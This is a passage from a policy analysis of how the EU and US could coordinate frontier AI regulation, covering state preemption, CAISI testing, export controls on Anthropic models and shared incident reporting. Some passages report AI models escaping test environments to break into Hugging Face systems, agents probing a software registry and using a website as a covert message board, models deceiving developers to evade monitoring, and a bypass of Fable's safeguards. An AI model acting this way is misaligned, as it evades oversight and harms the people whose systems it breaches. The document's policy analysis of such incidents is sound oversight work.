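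EPIC is right that even an agency can displace a state law only with authority from Congress. The task force can still argue in court that a state law burdens commerce between states. That argument became harder in 2023, when the Supreme Court rejected a similar challenge to California's ban on pork from tightly confined pigs, most of which comes from other states. By late November 2026, neither the task force nor the FTC's theory had produced a court ruling against a state AI law.

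But legal pressure can help change a state law without a court ruling. Elon Musk's xAI sued over Colorado's AI Act, and the Justice Department intervened on xAI's side, according to the law firm Pillsbury. In May, the state replaced the act with a weaker law before any judge had decided the case. The old act dealt with discrimination rather than catastrophic risk. Colorado's own politicians had long wanted to change it, so the lawsuit was probably only part of the reason.

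Jung (2026), in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, argues that overriding state laws will require support from both parties. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, attempted a bipartisan override in June with a draft called the Great American AI Act. The draft would have suspended state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but judged that its sweeping override would make it do more harm than good.

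The same two representatives have since written a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. It would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting, which are the main subjects of the California, New York and Illinois laws. But in November Trahan called for "floor preemption", which would leave more protective state laws in force. Under that approach, Europe would have a federal counterpart for the basic duties but would still have to deal with the states on anything stricter. A complete override would make negotiations simpler, though it could leave American developers with weaker duties than they have now.

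### What CAISI can require

CAISI tests models under voluntary agreements and can't require anything of a developer. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced three more agreements in May 2026, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, and developers often gave it versions with reduced or no safeguards. Few other governments have such good access. But a company can still refuse further testing or release a model that tested badly.

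The Trump administration kept to this approach in its executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). Developers may give the government access to powerful models for up to 30 days before they share them with other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency, not CAISI, decides which models qualify, based on their ability to carry out cyberattacks. Under the order's terms, nothing in this part authorises mandatory licensing or approval before release.

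Europe also has to consider how secure CAISI's position is within the US government. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the White House removed CAISI's new director in April after four days, and that in June the administration stopped the agency from publishing its assessments. CAISI's British counterpart has almost six times its funding. A House bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would write CAISI's tasks into law and raise its budget from about $15 million to $20 million. The bill would make CAISI a more dependable partner for the AI Office but would not give CAISI any power over developers.

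The president does have some power to compel companies under other laws. In 2023 Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War statute on military supplies, to make developers report on their most powerful models. Lawfare objects that Congress meant the relevant part of the act mainly to help the government administer the rest of it, so it is a weak basis for a lasting safety regime. Export controls are much stronger, as the administration showed ten days after its June order.

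### The order to Anthropic

On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, released three days earlier. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order applied inside and outside the United States and covered the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans.

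The government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards and used it to identify software vulnerabilities. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic says that less capable models could find the same flaws. An unnamed senior official quoted in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* instead blamed the company's response to the problem. Anthropic's tests may show that the danger was small, but they aren't evidence of how the company behaved towards officials.

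The order was an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it needs a licence for certain exports. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that such letters do not require sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model for national security. Congress gave the executive branch this power in 2018 and exempted most decisions under it from the ordinary rules on judicial review.

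In Europe the economic harm was probably modest. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) points out that businesses could do most of the same work with other models, and that Anthropic's older ones remained available. The political reaction was stronger, and politicians from France's Gabriel Attal to the Dutch nationalist Geert Wilders added to calls for European control over AI. The interruption also mattered for security. The EU had been negotiating access to Mythos for its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, because the model can find unknown software flaws before attackers do.

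Von der Leyen responded on 17 June at the G7 summit in Evian, with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in the audience. Hürriyet Daily News' *EU chief says Europe, US need to be 'strong partners in AI'* quotes her argument that both sides gain if Europeans can safely use the best models, because the two use each other's technology and have connected financial systems. She had to appeal to shared interests because the EU had no agreement with Washington that guaranteed access.

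The Commerce Department let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. According to DW, Lutnick wrote that he had lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to detect and address security risks proactively. Anthropic also promised to give American agencies earlier access to its most advanced models, tell them quickly about serious ways around its safeguards, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. Only Anthropic and the US government negotiated the terms on which Europeans regained access to Fable.

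Trade negotiators had little to do with any of this. Transformer describes a struggle for influence among White House staff, Treasury Secretary Bessent, business leaders and, to a lesser extent, Lutnick. Its account doesn't mention Greer, the US Trade Representative. Lutnick negotiates with the EU on tariffs and also oversees export controls, so he could raise access to models in a trade forum. But he would need the White House and the security agencies to back any promise he made there.

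Export controls are also an awkward tool for safety. They can keep a model from foreigners, but they don't directly require a developer to test it or report an incident. The government gets developers to do those things by making refusal worse for them. Kessler told the committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they ignore the voluntary process. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that major policy was increasingly being made through private letters instead of rules that apply to everyone. Anthropic itself supports giving the government power to block unsafe models, but wants that power set out in a statute with a transparent process. A statute would also help Europe, because the AI Office could read the American standard and decide how far to rely on it.

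### What the Commission can settle by itself

The European Commission has more authority over frontier AI than any American agency, and it can coordinate much without new legislation. It can publish guidance on interpreting the AI Act, assess whether a revised Code of Practice is adequate, and decide which developers to investigate. It could therefore encourage the Code's drafters to use the same incident form as California, or accept a good American test as evidence when it evaluates a model.

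The AI Act also allows the Commission to exchange confidential information with foreign regulatory authorities if they have an arrangement that adequately protects it. That would cover a future American regulator. It is less clear whether it covers CAISI, which tests models but does not regulate anyone.

The EU's Court of Justice has set some limits on these powers in cases about dealings with the United States. In 1991 the Commission signed an agreement with the US government on cooperation in competition cases. France objected, and in 1994 the Court annulled the Commission's decision to conclude it because only the member governments, acting in the Council, could conclude a binding agreement of that kind. The Council approved the agreement the following year, so the cooperation continued.

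France also challenged transatlantic guidelines on regulatory cooperation, but lost in 2004 because the guidelines were not binding. The Court warned, however, that the Commission is not entitled to agree to a text just because it is non-binding. In 2016 it annulled the Commission's decision to sign a non-binding text with Switzerland without the Council's approval. The Commission could probably agree to a technical arrangement between the AI Office and CAISI without that approval, but it might need it for a political declaration on how Europe will regulate frontier models.

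Parliament and the member governments have to agree before the EU can change the duties in Article 55 or create a procedure for recognising American law as equivalent. A binding treaty would normally need the Council's authorisation to open negotiations and Parliament's consent to conclude them. The treaty would take precedence over ordinary EU legislation, including the AI Act, so Parliament has reason to examine it carefully. In 2012 Parliament rejected the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement, which the EU and the United States had both signed, by 478 votes to 39.

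The Court can intervene even after the politicians have agreed. In 2017, at Parliament's request, it found that a planned agreement with Canada on airline passenger data was incompatible with fundamental rights, and the EU had to renegotiate it. The Court can also annul decisions that the Commission takes alone, as the data-transfer cases showed. The EU can make a stronger commitment than Washington can at present, but more people have to agree to it.

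### The prospects after the midterms

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026 and will take control in January. Uuk, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that the EU has renewed its push for a global agreement, hoping a weakened Trump will be easier to persuade. Von der Leyen saw the new Congress as an opening for talks on worldwide AI rules but did not expect quick results.

In September, House Democrats circulated a letter urging Trump to lead an international effort to set AI rules (Gold, 2026, *House Democrat pushes global effort on AI rules*). They addressed it to the president because Congress cannot conduct the negotiations itself.

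Congress can create the domestic law that an agreement would need. It could give a federal agency power over frontier developers, fund CAISI properly and direct either body to work with foreign regulators. It can also hold hearings on the export-control letters and refuse to override the state laws. But most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate, and overturning a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. Trump, who rejected global regulation of AI in November, could therefore block most of these measures until he leaves office in January 2029.

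A bargain is possible because Trump also needs something from Congress. The "one Federal Standard" he has demanded since November 2025 requires a statute. Democrats could offer a limited override of state laws in exchange for real federal duties. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, thinks the elections could bring a federal standard and closer ties to Europe without ending the patchwork of state laws. Floor preemption would have roughly that result, though it might give Trump too little for him to sign.

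Recent events support the sceptics. In *Can Congress Narrow the Transatlantic Tech Divide?* (Echikson and Bologa, 2026), Javier Carbonell of the European Policy Centre warns that Trump "retains extensive foreign policy powers and a legislative veto" and that trouble at home could make him more active abroad. Echikson and Bologa see AI safety as a possible area of convergence, but they report that the Trump administration blocked a French proposal this autumn for the G7 to coordinate safety evaluations and share information about incidents. The new Congress can't reverse that decision.

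### Dealing with the states directly

The EU could bypass the US federal government and talk directly to the states that have frontier AI laws. It opened an office in San Francisco in 2022 to deal with technology companies and Californian officials. Regulators also have a precedent for working together, since California's privacy agency and its French counterpart, the CNIL, signed a declaration in 2024 promising joint research and information sharing.

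The US Constitution forbids states to make treaties and requires Congress's consent for any "agreement or compact" with a foreign power. In cases between states, the Supreme Court has applied the second rule only to agreements that increase the states' power at the federal government's expense. California linked its carbon permit market with Quebec's in 2014, allowing companies in either place to use permits from the other. This is much deeper coordination than sharing reports. The first Trump administration sued over the link in 2019. A federal judge in Sacramento ruled for California twice in 2020, and the Biden administration dropped the appeal, so no higher court decided the question.

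An informal exchange between the AI Office and California's Office of Emergency Services would therefore have a good chance of surviving a lawsuit. It would have to leave out incident reports for now, because SB 53 lets state officials pass these to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but not to foreign regulators. California's legislature could add foreign regulators to that list. It could also let a report to the AI Office satisfy the state's reporting rule, as the law already permits for some federal reports. These changes would probably be legally safer than a signed agreement, because the legislature would be amending its own statute and promising the EU nothing. But the administration could still sue, arguing that California was conducting its own foreign policy.

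### Events that would settle who can commit

A federal frontier AI statute would do the most to establish who can make binding commitments for the United States, if it empowered an agency to inspect and penalise developers and to rely on foreign evidence. Congress allowed the FDA to rely on foreign evidence in 2012, and the agreement on medicine factories followed five years later. A statute that only wrote CAISI's current tasks into law would make information sharing more durable but would give the AI Office no American enforcement to rely on.

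If federal judges struck down SB 53 or a similar law, they would remove some of the few binding American duties that Europe could recognise. A ruling upholding the law would make California a safer partner, at least until Congress acted.

If the AI Office made an arrangement with an American body to exchange confidential test results, it would show how far the Commission can act alone, especially if a member government challenged the arrangement in the EU's courts. If the US government promised to notify Europe before restricting another frontier model, the next emergency would show whether the officials who control exports felt bound by a promise their colleagues had signed.

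## What a limited agreement on frontier AI could contain

The transatlantic agreements that lasted had several conditions in common. The table scores five earlier cases and frontier AI on them.

| | Regulator with its own powers on each side | Settled test methods | Evidence regulators can share | Costs of divergence felt by both | Legal basis that survives courts and elections | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
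| Personal data | Partly | No | Partly | Yes | No | Two of three agreements struck down |
| Electrical safety | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | Never in use |
| Chemical test data | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | In use since 1981 |
| Medicine factory inspections | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Complete for human medicines since 2019 |
| Clearing houses | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | In use since 2016 |
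| Frontier AI | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | No | None yet |

These are rough judgments, and five cases cannot prove that every condition is necessary. The row on medicines describes only the years after 2012. The agreement had been dormant for a long time before then.

The reasons for the AI scores are:

- Regulators: the AI Office can inspect and fine developers and has more than 40 people in its safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, but it has no federal counterpart, and state officials cannot reject a developer's safeguards as too weak.
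- Test methods: evaluators have no agreed method for most of the dangers, although some cyberattack tests come close.
- Evidence: regulators could easily exchange the basic facts of an incident, but not trade secrets or classified test results.
- Costs: developers pay for divergence in both markets, but the Trump administration's remedy is fewer European rules.
- Legal basis: the AI Act is secure, while Congress or a court could remove the state laws and any president could redirect CAISI.

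An agreement that relies on facts should therefore be easier to reach than one that relies on a shared judgment about risk.

### A common incident report

The easiest provision to include would be a single form for reporting serious incidents. A developer would fill it in once and send it to every authority entitled to a report.

Suppose a developer with $2 billion in annual revenue has signed the Code of Practice. It trained its model with 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations and offers it in Europe, California and New York. One day in February 2027 (day 0), the developer learns that the model has broken into a software firm's servers and copied customer records. The breach causes $40 million in damage, and nobody is hurt.

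Under the Code, this counts as a serious cybersecurity breach, so the developer must send the AI Office a first report by day 5. It must then send updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. If it sends the first report on day 5 and resolves the incident on day 40, it must send an update by day 33 and the final report by day 100.

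California and New York are probably owed nothing. The text of the amended RAISE Act, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, defines a "critical safety incident" as one of four things:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk comes about, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident;
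- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such behaviour do not count.

SB 53 uses the same four triggers. The breach injured nobody and cost 4% of the damage threshold, so only the fourth trigger could apply, and only if the model had hidden what it was doing from the company.

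If the model had also escaped the developer's control and shut down a clinic's equipment, injuring a patient, the third trigger would apply in both states.

| Rule | Recipient | Data theft only | Loss of control and an injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code of Practice | AI Office | Day 5 | Day 5, or day 2 if it seriously disrupts critical infrastructure |
| RAISE Act | An office in New York's Department of Financial Services | Nothing | Day 3 |
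| SB 53 | California's Office of Emergency Services | Nothing | Day 15 |
| Both state laws, if death or serious injury is imminent | A suitable authority, such as the police | Nothing | Day 1 |

Illinois could add another recipient, since its law also covers incident reporting, as the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) notes.

In the second case a shared form would save some work. Under SB 53's reporting section, as reproduced on the legal site Counsel Stack, a report must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. New York requires the same four things. The Code also calls for details of the harm, the chain of events and the company's response, and later the root cause. The developer could put the common facts on one page, finish it by day 3, and attach the extra European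 answers two days later. If each report carried a shared case number, regulators would gain more than the developer, because they could immediately tell that the reports described the same event.

The form would do nothing in the first case, where Brussels gets a report and the American states do not.

The mismatch is greater for a smaller model, trained with 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The Code still requires a report by day 5, but neither state requires one, even if someone has died, because the model is below their 10<sup>26</sup> threshold. California encourages developers to report such incidents voluntarily. Both states also count later training, so if the company had spent another 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations improving the model, the total would be 1.1 × 10<sup>26</sup> and their laws would apply.

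### The Commission's questions of November 2026

The first case resembles what happened in July 2026. While OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills in-house, the models got out of the test environment and broke into some systems at Hugging Face, which is based in New York. OpenAI reported the breach to the AI Office. California said that the breach did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The AI Office in Brussels was therefore the only frontier AI regulator with a claim to a report, although both companies are American.

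Even that claim is disputed. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that the Hugging Face breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that the law required a report even for this breach. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident lists deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disrupted infrastructure and breaches of fundamental rights. Only the Code names cyberattacks. The Act also exempts research, and both the Hugging Face breach and similar intrusions by Anthropic's models began in tests.

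The AI Office first asked the two companies about these incidents in October, after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to a Euronews report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). Uuk writes that in November the office asked about the number of incidents, their effects in the EU, the companies' response, and reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

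A common incident form could record the countries affected and the changes made. It could not show how many incidents occurred, because a company files a form only for events it considers serious. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that OpenAI filed no formal report on RubyGems, a software registry that its agents had targeted in May. Independent researchers revealed that case. OpenAI says its agents used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the researchers' claim that the agents had looked for flaws to exploit. It also did not report an incident in which its agents used a German-language website as a message board. OpenAI may have read the law correctly, but the AI Office cannot count incidents if each company sets its own threshold for reporting them.

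*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that the Commission could open formal investigations in December or January. The Commission says only that it is assessing the companies' replies. An investigation could settle whether the Act covers models that escape during testing. The American laws are clearer on this point, since both states' forms include a question about whether an incident involved internal use. A good common trigger would cover breaches that cause no injury, as the Code does, and expressly cover internal use, as the states' laws do.

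### Signing and sharing the form

The AI Office, California and New York could each adopt the same incident-reporting form without a new law or a signed agreement. The Commission already has a template for serious incidents, and both state laws leave the reporting mechanism to the responsible office. Adding serious breaches to the events that must be reported under the state laws would take a vote in each legislature.

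Sharing completed forms is harder. SB 53's list of permitted recipients leaves out foreign regulators, but New York's law lets its office send reports to "other governmental entities" at its discretion. That wording could cover the AI Office, though nobody seems to have tested it. Both states exempt the reports from their public-records laws, and New York's exemption also covers reports that its office passes on. But a state statute cannot bind the AI Office, which would have to give its own guarantee of confidentiality.

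Companies might respond by writing less. If a company's lawyers know that a report to New York will reach an authority that can fine the company 3% of its turnover, they will remove every sentence that New York law does not strictly require. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that the Commission's template makes clear that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. This partly addresses the worry, but the AI Office can still use the facts in a report to open a case.

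A better option is to split the incident report form into two parts. Regulators would share the first part, which would cover what happened, where, when and to whom. The second part, containing trade secrets, unfixed security flaws and the company's own analysis, would stay with the authority that received it. Regulators would learn less from each other than if they shared the whole form, but the AI Office would no longer depend on newspapers to learn about incidents that an American state already knew about.

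### SB 53's clause on federal rules

California already has a model for accepting another government's reporting rules. Its clause applies only to federal rules, and it works in four steps:

1. The Office of Emergency Services designates a federal law, regulation or guidance document. Its reporting requirements must be "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" California's, and its purpose must be to assess, detect or reduce catastrophic risk.
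2. A developer tells the office that it will comply by following the federal rule.
3. California treats the developer as compliant for as long as it meets the federal requirements. If it breaks them, it has also broken California law.
4. If the federal rule stops meeting the conditions, the office must revoke the designation.

New York has copied the clause and also requires developers to send the state a copy of each report when they send the original to federal authorities.

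California's design is better than the EU's equivalence decisions in finance because the state keeps the power to punish a developer that breaks the other government's rule. The state office must also revoke a designation when the rules diverge, while the Commission can keep or withdraw an equivalence decision for political reasons, as it did with the Swiss stock exchanges.

California's legislature could extend the clause to Europe by changing "federal" to "federal or foreign", but the Code would not clearly pass the test. Its deadlines never exceed California's 15 days, and it covers breaches that injure nobody. But it does not require a 24-hour warning for imminent danger, and it does not clearly cover a model that deceives its developer without causing harm. Most of its deadlines are also longer than New York's 72 hours. The Code's drafters could close these gaps by revising it, without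 amending the AI Act.

A second route would not require California to amend its law, because the clause allows for guidance documents, which need not be binding. CAISI could work out reporting guidance with the AI Office. If the guidance were strict enough, California could designate it, and it would then count under state law. The current administration is unlikely to try this because it has told CAISI to guard against burdensome foreign regulation.

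### Accepting each other's model evaluations

The second possible provision would follow the OECD's system for chemical tests, in which governments accept each other's data but draw their own conclusions. Suppose CAISI used an agreed method and found that a model could break into 14 of 20 practice networks. The AI Office would accept that result but might still demand stronger safeguards. California's attorney general would ask only whether the developer had done what its own framework requires at that level of capability.

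The AI Office can already take a good American test into account, so Europe would not need a new law. The American states would not need one either, because no state official has to approve a developer's test results. At first, then, only Europe would give the other side's tests legal effect. A federal regulator could change that, as could the Illinois auditors from 2028. CAISI and the AI Office could sign a technical arrangement now, preferably with the British institute as a third laboratory.

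The AI Office has reason to want a limited agreement. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI* describes European officials negotiating with OpenAI for access to its model and finding Anthropic less cooperative. Since August the AI Office has been able to demand access, but its small safety staff cannot repeat every American test.

Some American results will be secret. A report that shows exactly how a model attacked a power grid is itself dangerous, and the NSA has a leading role in choosing which models the government examines. The EU and the United States have had an agreement on protecting classified information since 2007, which provides a legal channel for sharing such results but doesn't oblige either side to share anything.

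Secrecy also limits how the AI Office could use a result. A developer facing a fine has the right to see the preliminary findings and reply. In its 2013 *Kadi* judgment on terrorism sanctions, the EU's Court of Justice held that governments could not use secrecy to keep evidence from the judges. The AI Office could use a classified warning to decide what to investigate, but it should then run its own test and base any penalty on the findings.

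Accepting one shared test could make both sides less safe. Developers would have a single test to train for, and both regulators would miss any danger that the test missed. To reduce these risks, the two sides could publish the method, keep some of the tasks secret and, unlike governments in the OECD system, reserve the right to test again. These steps would reduce the money saved, but regulators could spend testing time on dangers that the shared test does not cover.

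### Recognising one safety framework

Under the hardest arrangement, a developer would submit one safety framework, and approval or supervision on one side would be enough for the other.

A careful developer could already meet all the written requirements of the RAISE Act and the Code with one document, but two sets of officials would still judge it under different laws. The RAISE Act lists ten subjects that a framework must describe, including risk thresholds, safeguards, outside assessors, security of the model weights and risks from internal use. The Code covers most of them and adds harmful manipulation.

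*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends that governments begin with high-level principles, because the risks are poorly understood, and have regulators closely oversee how developers apply them. The AI Act works roughly like this. When a law requires "adequate" security, the official who decides what is adequate determines most of what the law requires. California does not review whether a developer's standard is high enough, so if Europe recognised a framework supervised there, it would replace the AI Office's judgment with the developer's own.

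The EU would first have to amend the AI Act, and the United States lacks the federal regulator that would be the natural signatory.

Recognition could also draw developers to the weaker regime. Suppose review by the AI Office typically takes a developer two months and $30 million in extra safeguards, while supervision in California takes neither. If a California filing opened both markets, every developer that could choose would file there. Mistral would then ask the Commission for the same treatment. The Commission, which has eased bank rules to match American leniency, would find it hard to refuse.

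One response is for each side to recognise the other's rules one duty at a time, and only where they are at least as strict as its own. The AI Office could accept an American inspection of how a company protects its model weights and still decide for itself how much risk is acceptable. This would work if the office were willing to withdraw recognition when American standards slipped, even under the threat of tariffs, a willingness it has not yet had to show.

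Recognition is safer when the side with the looser rule accepts compliance with the stricter one. If California accepted a framework that had passed European review, it would lose little protection, provided the company still published the full text and remained liable in California for breaking it. A company that had to satisfy Europe anyway would then have less reason to ask for weaker rules at home. OpenAI asked California for something like this in 2025, and the state declined.

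California may be moving closer to Europe on its own. In August 2026, OpenAI said that SB 53 should "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). In September, Governor Newsom ordered new safety rules, reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed in 2024, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). In November, his office announced next steps on "mandatory safety standards and oversight" (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*).

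*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, argues that California also needs stronger outside evaluation and fuller information on serious incidents. More disclosure would mainly help with the common form. Recognizing frameworks would become realistic only if California gave an official the power to find a framework inadequate, because the AI Office would then have an American judgment to compare with its own.
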